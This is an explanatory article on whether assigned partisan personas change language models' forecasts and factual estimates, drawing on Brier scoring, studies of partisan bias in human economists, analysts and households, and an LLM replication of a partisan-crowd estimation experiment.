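# How assigned personas and identities change language models' forecasts and factual estimates

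## Forecasts, estimates and assigned identities

Persona prompting means telling an AI language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Republican, a Chinese diplomat or a veteran economist. Social scientists use it to imitate survey respondents, and developers use it to try to get better answers. People also ask these models for forecasts, such as the chance of a recession, and factual estimates, such as the size of last year's trade deficit. It therefore matters whether an assigned identity changes those numbers and whether it makes them less accurate.

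Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that US unemployment will be higher twelve months from now than it is today. They ask once with no persona, once after the instruction "You are a progressive Democrat who holds strong liberal values", and once after "You are a conservative Republican who holds strong traditional values". (Both sentences come from persona prompts in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026).) If the answers are 58, 70 and 50 percent respectively, they aren't enough on their own to conclude that the personas have made the model biased, or that one persona is a worse forecaster than the other.

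### Why one answer is not enough

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. In most chatbots, the prompt begins with a system prompt, which users don't see and where a developer sets out how the model should behave. A persona is an identity assigned to the model. It is usually in the system prompt, though developers can also train one into the model. The default answer is what the model produces without a persona or any information about the user.

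Prompts that assign no persona are rarer than one might think. The standard bot prompt from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI "bots", opens by assigning a generic one: "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job."

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives varying answers. Turning the randomness down does not fully remove this variation. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) give two further causes in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*: a model that searches for news may find different pages each time, and the low-level computation varies slightly between runs, which users generally cannot prevent.

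A model's forecasts usually vary little across repeated runs. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), four models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, and the typical forecast had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers requested three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96 percent of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. However, forecasts from DeepSeek, one of the models in the cancer-trial study, jumped between 0 and 100 percent on about a fifth of the trials in a six-run test.

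If single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one answer from each of two personas has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a 3-point difference is weak evidence that the persona affects the answer. With ten runs per persona, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.9. On a question where the model flips between 0 and 100, it can still be 22 points even with ten runs each, which is more than the difference between the two personas in the unemployment example.

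The persona gap is therefore the difference between a model's *average* answers under two personas, with the question and the data held fixed. It is easy to fail to hold the data fixed. If the model does its own web searches, a Republican persona might search for different things, and the gap would then reflect differences in what the model read as well as how it reasoned. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, avoided the same problem when comparing models by giving each one identical news and market prices. Persona studies can likewise give each persona the same information.

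### Forecasts, factual estimates and opinions

A forecast is a probability or number for something not yet known. A factual estimate is a number for a quantity that already has a true value, such as last year's unemployment rate. Both can be checked against a correct answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this criterion to set the scope of their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, which includes predictions that can be scored once the outcome is known and excludes unscorable commentary.

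If a model gives different figures for last year's unemployment rate when assigned Democratic and Republican personas, at least one of the figures is wrong. The personas may also disagree about whether the government should spend more to reduce unemployment, but that is a matter of opinion that no future event will settle, and the model is following its instructions by answering differently.

Whether a question calls for a forecast or a factual estimate depends partly on when the model's training data ends. A model whose data ends in 2023 has to forecast the result of the 2024 US election, while one whose data ends in 2026 may be able to recall it. Xu and colleagues treat this leak of outcomes through training data as a main threat to "backtests", in which researchers score models on events that have already happened. In persona research, a persona that appears to change a model's forecast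 may instead be changing how the model reports an outcome it learned in training.

A model can also answer incorrectly even when it has stored the relevant fact. Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 events from before the end of their training data. GPT-5 was right on every economic and political event it reported recalling, while Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong on almost all the political and weather events they reported recalling. These are 2025 models, and newer ones presumably do better, but an assigned identity could still influence a model's answer when the model is partly guessing.

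### How well AI systems forecast

Shifts in AI forecasts matter more now that the forecasts are no longer poor. The usual human comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems on its benchmark had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

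The institute extrapolates from human figures that date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters behind those figures had worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were mostly copying market prices. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the answer, but both objections seem fair.

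The complaint about the human side does not apply to Metaculus's tournaments, where ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and can talk to each other. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question. Their lead was 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, and the summer lead was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points means that the professionals gave what actually happened, on average, a probability roughly 22 percent higher in relative terms than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 means about 0.3 percent higher. Individually, the best humans are still ahead, since professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking.

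Forecasters have also changed their own views. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, previously judged that language models could not compete with the best humans but now thinks they are close. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Most of these systems are specialised ones that search for evidence and combine many forecasts. Alexander estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind them, and lists conditional forecasts (if the Democrats win the next election, how does the chance of a stock market crash change?) as an open problem.

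### Whose identity it is

The identity in an exchange can be the model's, assigned through a persona, or the user's. The user may state it, for example by mentioning being a lifelong Republican, or the model may guess it from indirect signs, such as opinions from earlier conversations. A user identity cue is any stated or implied information about the user's identity.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of a question to illustrate why assigned identities should not change a model's factual answers. One model is given the persona of a 20-year-old American woman and asked, "are you old enough to drive?" A second is told that its user is a 20-year-old American woman, who asks whether she is old enough. A third, with no identity assigned to it or its user, is asked whether a 20-year-old American woman is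 old enough. All three should give the same answer.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered the views of Republican and Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for later conversations, and separately into its custom instructions. When they then asked about other topics, the replies for the Republican voter focused more on economic results. This is a change in wording and emphasis, which can occur without any change in an estimate.

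Wedgwood and colleagues also distinguish the task of predicting how a member of some group would answer. The question "What would a Republican say the unemployment rate is?" has a correct answer even when Republicans are wrong about unemployment. A persona prompt is ambiguous between the two tasks, because a model told to answer *as* a Republican might estimate unemployment or imitate what Republicans say about it.

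### Scoring a forecast

The error in a factual estimate is its distance from the true value. Forecasts are harder to score because a good forecast can precede a surprising outcome. Counting right and wrong calls ignores how confident the forecasts were. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The usual measure is therefore the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

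Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for missing the true chance. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the chance they believe is right. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true chance is 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 1, which makes the same yes-or-no prediction, has an expected score of 0.40.

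If the true chance that unemployment rises is 60 percent, the Democratic persona's forecast of 70 percent and the Republican persona's forecast of 50 percent both have an expected score of 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. The forecasts are 20 points apart but equally accurate in expectation. Their average, 60 percent, has a better expected score of 0.24.

The average does better because of a mathematical identity that Aitchison and colleagues use to explain why combining forecasts helps: the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members, minus their average squared distance from the mean. Here each persona is 0.1 from the mean, so the average forecast's squared error is 0.01 lower than the personas' average squared error. The identity guarantees that the average forecast does better than the typical member, but not necessarily better than the best one. If the true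 chance were 80 percent, the Democratic persona would score 0.17, which is better than the average forecast's 0.20, and the Republican persona would score 0.25. The gap between the personas therefore does not by itself show which persona is worse, or whether either is worse than the default.

A difference of 0.01 in Brier score is more than a quarter of the gap between the best (0.184) and weakest (0.219) of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) achieved an improvement of that size by averaging ten runs of a single GPT-5.1 forecaster, which lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. In a persona study, comparing a ten-run persona average with a single default answer would therefore attribute to the persona a gain that came from averaging.

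Nobody ever sees the true chance of a single event, so in practice researchers look at many forecasts together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, after grouping forecasts by the probability they state, one can split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. For example, events given a 70 percent probability should happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall.

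The split matters because later adjustment can repair only one of the two kinds of damage. If a persona adds 10 points to every forecast, subtracting 10 points restores reliability, but no adjustment can recover the information lost when a persona blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events. The damage in DeepSeek's cancer-trial forecasts was largely repairable. Most of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and they scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from predicting the average completion rate for every trial. A standard statistical correction for over- or underconfidence improved the score to 0.148.

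### Three questions for every study

A study of identities and estimates can answer up to three separate questions:

1. Did the answer move, compared with the default or with another persona?
2. Did it move the way real members of the group differ?
3. Did accuracy change?

Wedgwood and colleagues found that persona and country cues could move models' answers without bringing them much closer to those of real people. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study, to four models, with cues for 13 combinations of language and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, personas moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.193 on average but brought them only 0.031 closer to those of real respondents. When a prompt stated the user's country, Qwen3-235B's answers moved by 0.169 and ended up very slightly further from those of that country's respondents. These questions concern values,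 so accuracy in the sense of question 3 doesn't apply.

When a question has a true answer, making a persona more like the people it represents can make its answer less accurate. If real Democrats and Republicans misjudge unemployment in opposite directions, personas that copy them perfectly will make the same errors. Such personas would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but not an official who wants the actual unemployment rate.

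Accuracy is also by far the hardest of the three to establish. Twenty or thirty runs on one question can reveal a 20-point gap, but detecting the resulting loss of accuracy takes far more data. If a persona overshoots by 10 points on every question and the true chances are all around 60 percent, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01 per question. Because outcomes vary by chance, the difference in score has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions. It therefore takes nearly 400 independent questions before the expected loss is two standard errors above zero. A persona study that finds no significant change in Brier score on 50 forecasting questions has not shown that the persona is harmless.

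## How partisanship shifts human forecasts

Judging whether a Republican persona shifts a model's forecasts realistically requires knowing how the forecasts of real Republicans and Democrats differ. Economists have looked for partisan bias among professional forecasters, company executives and households. Partisan bias is a systematic difference between the estimates of opposing parties' supporters, with each side's estimates favouring its own party. Professional economists show a small bias in their growth forecasts and little in their other forecasts. Households show a much larger bias, which reverses when the presidency changes parties.

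### Professional economists

The Wall Street Journal regularly asks economists at banks, consulting firms and universities to forecast the US economy and, unlike most organisers of such surveys, publishes their names. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used the names to look up political donations, voter registrations and partisan jobs. They identified the party of 122 of more than 300 forecasters (Lakdawala, 2025, *Even professional economists can't escape political bias*).

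Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters expected GDP to grow 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points faster than Democratic forecasters did. Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) puts this gap at 10 to 15 percent of average growth over its 1986–2023 sample. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made almost identical forecasts.

More detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) presented in July 2023. It covers 55 Democratic and 56 Republican forecasters. This table gives their average forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead, in percent:

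| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 2.60 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| Republican president | 2.68 | 3.11 | 0.44 |

(The second gap differs slightly from the forecasts shown because of rounding.)

The estimated partisan bias is 0.40 points, which is the gap under Republican presidents minus the gap under Democratic ones. The subtraction removes any general tendency of Republican economists to be more optimistic than Democratic ones. A stricter calculation, which also adjusts for each forecaster's usual level and for the economic conditions of each month, gives 0.45. The estimate stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 when the researchers left out one presidency at a time, so no single presidency produces the result.

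The Democrats' forecasts hardly depend on who is president, while the Republicans' rise by almost half a point when a Republican is president. This may reflect Republican optimism, but the averages alone can't establish that, because growth prospects might really have been better under Republican presidents. In that case, unbiased forecasts would have risen too, and the Democrats would be the ones who failed to adjust.

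Accuracy is better evidence. Under Republican presidents, the Republicans' average forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points and the Democrats' by 2.96. Under Democratic presidents, the misses were 1.39 and 1.33. Republicans were slightly less accurate in general and clearly less accurate when their own party held office, and the 2025 version reports the same pattern. However, all four US recessions that started between 1986 and 2023 did so under Republican presidents. When growth collapses, the more optimistic forecaster is further off, whatever the reason for the optimism. The gap between the two parties' forecasts is therefore better established than its effect on accuracy.

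The size of the gap has barely changed between versions of the paper, although the sample has grown a lot. Kay and colleagues' February 2023 draft, which covered only three presidents, from 2003 to 2020, and matched about 76 of 147 forecasters to a party, also found a gap of 0.4 points. Their interpretation has changed more, from describing Democrats as less optimistic under Republican presidents in that draft to attributing the gap to Republican optimism in the 2025 version. In July 2023 they listed differences in prior beliefs, information and economic models as possible causes without choosing among them. In the 2025 version they settled on beliefs about tax cuts.

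Kay and colleagues found no such gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. For unemployment six months ahead, the July 2023 estimate of the gap was 0.01 points with a standard error of 0.05, so any gap was probably small. The inflation estimate was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap of 0.3 points would still be compatible with the data. In at least one exception, as inflation rose under Joe Biden, Republican forecasters predicted more of it than Democratic forecasters did.

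Kay and colleagues explain the difference between topics with a model in which forecasters combine a prior belief with a noisy signal from the data. In its simplest form,

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal, with w = s² / (s² + v²),

where s² is the variance of the noise in the signal and v² is the forecaster's uncertainty about the prior, also as a variance. Two forecasters who see the same signal, but whose priors differ by d, will give forecasts that differ by w × d. Suppose their priors differ by one point. If the signal is as uncertain as the prior, w is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by half a point. If the signal's variance is only a twentieth of the prior's, w is about 0.05 and the disagreement almost disappears. GDP is harder to forecast than unemployment or interest rates, so politics has more room to influence the answer.

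### Analysts, executives and central bank staff

Stock analysts show a similar bias in their forecasts for individual companies. Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, matched analysts and CEOs to voter records and compared analysts who covered the same firm at the same time. Analysts from a different party than the CEO forecast earnings 9 to 10 percent lower, and their errors were 12 to 15 percent larger.

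In a given year, the same analyst was more pessimistic about firms whose CEO belonged to the other party, so differences in skill or temperament between Democratic and Republican analysts can't explain the pattern. Pessimism also rose when a firm appointed a new CEO from the opposite party, while the previous CEO's party had no significant effect. Investors don't seem to correct for this, since share prices responded about equally to forecast revisions from both kinds of analyst.

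Stuart, Wang and Willis (2025), in *CEO partisan bias and management earnings forecast bias*, found that CEOs whose party held the presidency issued more over-optimistic earnings forecasts than other CEOs. They classified each CEO by the party that received most of his or her donations and used forecasts from 2005 to 2018, according to Smith School of Business' *Why Partisan CEOs Wear Rose-Coloured Glasses*. Part of the optimism came from overestimating customer demand, which led the firms to invest too much. More able CEOs were less biased. Real benefits from a president the CEO supports, such as lighter regulation, wouldn't explain the bias, because correctly anticipating them wouldn't make the forecasts too high. Niccum (2022), in *Partisan alignment of CEOs and US president increases biased optimism*, describes a second study with a similar result.

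The available data on staff forecasters at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, don't show which party each one supports. *Inflated Expectations* (Gandrud and Grafström, 2015) compared the staff's internal inflation forecasts with actual inflation from 1969 to 2007. Forecasts made two quarters ahead were on average 11 percent too low under Republican presidents and 13 percent too high under Democratic ones. If actual inflation were 3 percent, errors of that size would mean forecasts of about 2.7 and 3.4 percent.

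Gandrud and Grafström think the staff relied on a rule of thumb that Democratic governments cause more inflation. They also tested whether the staff wanted to help one party by influencing interest rates. If so, the errors should have grown as elections approached, when a boost to the economy wins votes, but they didn't. Staff donations also give little sign of hostility to Democrats. According to Axios' *Trump allies believe the Federal Reserve leans left* (2024), donations from across the Federal Reserve system were about evenly split in 2000, and 92 percent went to Democrats in the 2024 election cycle.

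This concerns the president's party, not the forecaster's, so it isn't partisan bias as defined above. It's still a useful comparison for language models, since a model with no persona could follow the same rule of thumb. But the evidence is thin. The sample includes only three Democratic presidential terms, and many of the largest underestimates date from the Nixon and Ford years, when oil shocks would have surprised forecasters under any president. The staff's largest recent error also doesn't fit the pattern. Peneva, Rudd and Villar's *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* reports that the staff badly underestimated post-pandemic inflation, most of which came under a Democratic president.

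### Households

Ordinary people's forecasts shift much more. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada working paper, studied expectations around the 12 US presidential elections from 1980 to 2024. One of their surveys asks for the probability that US unemployment will be higher in twelve months, as in the unemployment example. The table shows how the answers of the winning side's supporters changed after the last three elections, relative to the losing side's, in percentage points:

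| Election | Winning side | Chance of higher unemployment | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Republicans | −7.4 | −0.4 |
| 2020 | Democrats | −7.7 | −1.3 |
| 2024 | Republicans | −11.2 | −1.4 |

Each time, supporters of the winner became more optimistic about the national economy, but their optimism about their own lives didn't rise nearly as much. People's estimates of their chance of losing their own job shifted detectably only in 2024, and the evidence for that shift was weak. Republicans and Democrats didn't change their spending in different directions around the 2016 and 2020 elections. Koh and colleagues argue that this makes sense because people base spending on their own prospects. It would also make sense if some respondents didn't fully believe their answers about the national economy and were just supporting their side, which researchers call expressive responding.

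The surveys rarely recorded which party people supported, so the researchers guessed it from characteristics such as age, education, income and place of residence. They could check some of their guesses in the University of Michigan's consumer survey, and 56.7 percent of those were right. Wrong guesses mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap, so the real shifts in national expectations are probably larger than those in the table. Wrong guesses could also hide small shifts in personal expectations. It is therefore safer to conclude that personal expectations move much less than national ones, rather than not at all.

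Partisan gaps in forecasts were already wide around the elections of 1980 and 1984, and they widened again after 2016. But partisan factors account for at most 10 percent of the variation between people's forecasts for the national economy, less than differences in personal circumstances do. Party is therefore a poor guide to what any one person expects, even when the average Republican and the average Democrat are far apart.

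The partisan gap in inflation expectations reversed around the 2024 election. *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations* (Farhart and Struby, 2025) cites the Michigan survey's median expectations for inflation over the following year. In November 2022, with Biden in office, the median Republican expected 6 percent and the median Democrat 3 percent. In December 2024, after Donald Trump's victory, the median Republican expected no inflation and the median Democrat expected 5 percent. Trump had not yet taken office, so the election result was enough to change expectations.

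Medians from separate months may differ because different people answered. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, address this by surveying the same panel once before and once after the 2024 election. They too found that Democrats reported heightened inflation expectations.

In their own survey of 1,000 adults just before the election, Farhart and Struby also asked for a factual estimate of inflation over the past twelve months. The published figure was about 2.6 percent. Republicans' average estimate was 3.5 percentage points higher than Democrats', and their forecasts for the next twelve months were 2.9 points higher, so the parties disagreed more about the published figure than about the future.

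The forecast gap fell from 2.9 points to 0.8 after Farhart and Struby adjusted for personal characteristics and for people's beliefs about past inflation and inflation over the next ten years. Most of the disagreement about next year's inflation therefore goes along with disagreement about past and long-run inflation. Partisanship may also influence those beliefs, so its full effect could be larger than 0.8 points.

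The gap was largest among respondents who knew the most about politics. The estimates also suggest that skill with numbers widens the gap and knowledge of economics narrows it, but these two effects are less certain. Struby and Farhart (2024) had found a similar role for political knowledge around the 2022 midterms in *Inflation Expectations and Political Polarization*, where the gap came from respondents who knew a lot about politics and had little trust in other people. A language model has extensive knowledge of both politics and economics, so we can't tell from these results whether its knowledge would widen or narrow the gap.

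### Elections

People also tend to expect their own side to win. In surveys from the eight US presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, respondents who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected him to lose by about four to one (Granberg and Brent, 1983, *When Prophecy Bends*).

That ratio groups people who think their candidate will win narrowly with people who are certain of victory. In *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, Delavande and Manski (2012) instead asked for probabilities, covering the 2008 presidential election and several statewide elections in 2010. Committed supporters of opposing candidates differed by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points on the chance that a given candidate would win. This gap is large, given that the news media publish polls constantly and hardly any voter has private information.

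Polls don't close the gap between partisans' forecasts, partly because people respond to them unevenly. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 US residents before the 2016 election whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. They then showed participants polling evidence that favoured one candidate or the other, and asked again who would win. Participants changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Supporters of opposing candidates can therefore see the same mix of polls and still make very different forecasts.

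### Information, economic models and wishes

Partisans might disagree because they have seen different information, have different views of how the economy works, or engage in motivated reasoning, which means weighing the evidence in favor of the outcome they want.

Differences in information can't fully explain the partisan gap in forecasts. Duchin and Lee's analysts cover the same companies and have access to the same earnings calls, in which executives discuss results and take questions. Analysts from a different party than the CEO reacted more strongly when the CEO was negative about the firm, and less strongly when the CEO was negative about the wider economy. They didn't need to know the CEO's party to react this way. Among households, Farhart and Struby found that recent television viewing explained only part of the gap. Partisans also interpret news differently. In *When News Isn't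 Just News*, Jeong, Jo and Shim (2025) used Michigan survey data from 2006 to 2024 and found that supporters of the president's party consistently took a more favourable view of economic news.

The best evidence that partisan forecasters use different economic models concerns tax cuts. Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public discussion, as measured by Google searches. Lakdawala concludes that Republican economists genuinely believe tax cuts do more for growth. This would explain why the gap appears only under Republican presidents, two of whom passed large tax cuts during the sample period. But tax cuts tend to be in the news when a Republican government is about to pass them, which is also when Republicans have most reason to feel pleased, so the timing is also consistent with wishful thinking.

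The unemployment forecasts are another check on whether Republican forecasters sincerely expected faster growth. Economists commonly assume that an extra point of growth over a year lowers unemployment by about half a point. A forecaster who expects annual growth to be 0.4 points higher should then expect unemployment to be about 0.1 points lower after six months. The July 2023 estimate of the unemployment gap was only 0.01, nearly two standard errors short of that. This counts slightly against sincerity, but someone who thinks tax cuts make the economy more productive could expect faster growth without lower unemployment.

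Koh and colleagues found that people who expected future government policies to benefit them personally also expected the national economy to do better. They may believe those policies work, or they may assume that what's good for them is good for the country.

Of these studies, the election experiment by Tappin and colleagues best separates the explanations, because the researchers controlled the new information and measured what participants wanted separately from what they already believed. A forecast of who will win also depends much less on economic theory than a forecast of growth does. Among the economic studies, Duchin and Lee come closest to holding information fixed, but they can't tell whether an analyst's politics affect forecasts through economic beliefs or through wishes.

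### What a model would have to show

A persona experiment can copy the design of the forecaster study. Researchers would give a Democratic and a Republican persona the same economic data, once with a Democratic president in office and once with a Republican, and calculate the same four averages. The model's answers would resemble human partisan bias if they had the following features:

- Each persona is more optimistic about the national economy when its own party holds the presidency. If the Republican persona forecasts lower unemployment under *every* president, it's just a more optimistic persona.
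- The size fits the people that the persona represents. For professional economists, that means 0.3 to 0.4 points of GDP growth. For ordinary voters, it means a swing of at least 7 to 11 points in the probability of higher unemployment when their party wins, and a gap of 20 to 30 points on who will win an election.
- The gap appears on the right topics. Economist personas should differ on growth and hardly at all on unemployment or interest rates. Voter personas should differ on national unemployment and inflation, and much less on their own jobs and finances.
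- The gap responds to a change of power. Between voter personas it should reverse, and it should start to do so once the election result is known. Between economist personas it should shrink to almost nothing under a Democratic president.

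## Partisan personas and questions with a known answer

Factual questions about recent economic history are the most direct test of whether a partisan persona biases a model, because Republicans and Democrats misjudge the answers in predictable directions and anyone can look up the correct ones. For *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) used eight such questions in an experiment with 1,120 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) later gave the same questions to language models playing Republicans and Democrats, in a paper with the same title.

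### The experiment

In the human version, participants gave an estimate, then twice saw the average estimate of other members of their own party and could revise their answer. Each person gave three estimates per question and never saw the other party's answers. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), Becker stressed that participants were motivated to be accurate, which makes expressive responding less likely than in an ordinary opinion poll.

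Chuang and colleagues replaced each participant with an agent, a copy of a language model that plays one person and keeps its earlier answers in memory. They used GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Vicuna-33B, an open-source model. Each run had 35 Democratic and 35 Republican agents. After the first round, every agent received the average answer of four others from its own party. The researchers did 12 runs to match the 12 human groups, producing about 20,000 estimates for each version of the experiment.

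There were eight versions, one for each combination of two models, two kinds of persona and two kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the estimate. The simple persona was "A typical Democrat in the USA" or the Republican equivalent. For the detailed personas, GPT-4 wrote 35 short biographies per party, each giving the person's age, job, home town and strength of party feeling. One Republican is Juan Rodriguez, a 45-year-old construction worker in Texas who wants secure borders.

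Real Republicans and Democrats gave systematically different answers to five of the questions:

| Question | True value | Party with the higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate in December 2016 | 4.9% | Republicans |
| US tax revenue as a share of GDP in 2010 | 14.6% | Republicans |
| Military share of federal spending in 2016 | 15% | Democrats |
| Change in the number of unauthorised immigrants from Mexico, 2007 to 2016 | −27.8% | Republicans |
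| Change in the unemployment rate over Barack Obama's presidency | −46% | Republicans |

No partisan difference was expected on the other three questions, which were about donations to John Kerry's 2004 campaign, the ethnic make-up of California and the number of US soldiers killed in Iraq.

### Measuring partisan bias

The questions have different units, so Chuang and colleagues express each group's error as a percentage of the true value:

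error = 100 × (group's average estimate − true value) / true value.

The partisan bias on a question is then

bias = (Republican error − Democratic error) × d,

where d is 1 or −1, whichever makes the bias positive when the two groups differ in the same direction as real partisans.

Suppose Republican agents put unemployment in December 2016 at 9.8 percent on average and Democratic agents put it at 7.35 percent. The true value is 4.9 percent, so the Republican agents' error is 100 percent and the Democratic agents' error is 50 percent. Real Republicans give the higher estimates on this question, so d is 1 and the bias is 50 percent of the true value.

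Like the persona gap, this bias measures disagreement rather than accuracy. If both groups lowered their estimates by 2.45 points, the bias would still be 50, even though the Democrats would then be exactly right.

The measure can also produce large numbers from moderate disagreements. If Republicans guess that the number of unauthorised immigrants from Mexico rose by 20 percent and Democrats guess that it fell by 10 percent, they are 30 points apart. Dividing that gap by the size of the true change, a fall of 27.8 percent, gives a bias of 108. An average over several questions therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

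That average covers only the five partisan questions. The human bias was 17.67 on the first half of the questionnaire, which has two partisan questions, and 43.8 on the second half, which has three. These combine to the published overall figure of 33.35 only if the neutral questions are excluded.

### How biased the agents were

The table shows the average partisan bias in each version and how much the groups' average error changed from the first round to the third. Both are percentages of the true value, and a negative change means the groups became more accurate.

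| Who answered | Persona | Step-by-step reasoning | Partisan bias | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 33.4 | −33.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | No | 5.2 | −7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | Yes | 3.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simple | No | −24.9 | −3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simple | Yes | −22.2 | −2.1 |
| Vicuna | Detailed | No | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Vicuna | Detailed | Yes | 5.7 | +2.9 |
| Vicuna | Simple | No | −0.1 | +0.5 |
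| Vicuna | Simple | Yes | 3.9 | +0.6 |

With detailed personas, both models were biased in the same direction as humans, but at most about a sixth as much. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a human-like partisan bias, which is accurate about the direction but overstates the size. The standard errors are all below 1 point, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. But every run used the same few questions, so the standard errors provide little evidence about whether the result holds for other political questions.

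The simple personas did worse. GPT-3.5 playing "typical" partisans showed a substantial bias in the wrong direction, and Vicuna showed little or none.

Chuang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible cause is a missing minus sign. For example, the true change in unemployment under Obama is −46 percent. If a Democratic agent has in mind a fall of 40 percent and a Republican agent a fall of 10 percent, answers of −40 and −10 give a bias of +65, but answers of 40 and 10 give a bias of −65. Two of the five partisan questions have negative answers, so this mistake could easily reverse the average. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 had a bias of −27 on the half of the questionnaire with both of those questions and +2 on the other half. That fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the half with the −27 bias also includes the question about military spending.

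Detailed personas may work better than the phrase "a typical Republican" because a biography can include a view on the question's topic, which gives the model a hint about which way to lean. Two of the five partisan questions are about immigration and taxes. Juan Rodriguez's biography mentions border security, and another Republican, Charles Matthews, supports lower taxes.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning on partisan bias is unclear because the paper's text and results table disagree. According to the text, reasoning raised bias by 13.64 points on average, but in the table the average increase is about 1.6 points and the largest in any version is 4.1. For GPT-3.5 with detailed personas, reasoning lowered the bias from 5.2 to 3.4. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures reproduce the text's other main comparison, a 15.5-point difference between detailed and simple personas.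 If so, step-by-step reasoning made little difference to partisan bias.

None of the eight versions includes agents without a persona, so the experiment can't show how far a Republican or Democratic persona moved either model from its default answer, or whether the default would have been more accurate. Such agents would have been easy to add, and their absence matters because the true values were all public years before these models' training data ended. A model that has stored the December 2016 unemployment rate could answer correctly under any persona, so a small bias might reflect good recall rather than weak role-play. But recall can't fully explain the results, because in the version where the average error fell by 7.6 points, it must have been at least 7.6 points to begin with.

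### Beliefs written into the prompt

Chuang and colleagues' published prompt template has a slot right after the persona for what they call an "induced bias". For the question about the unemployment rate, Republican agents get a sentence saying they believe Obama "did a poor job" of bringing unemployment down, while Democratic agents get the same sentence with "good" in place of "poor". The researchers wrote such sentences for all five partisan questions and none of the neutral ones, choosing them to match the differences that Becker and colleagues had found among people. They don't specify in the paper which runs included these sentences.

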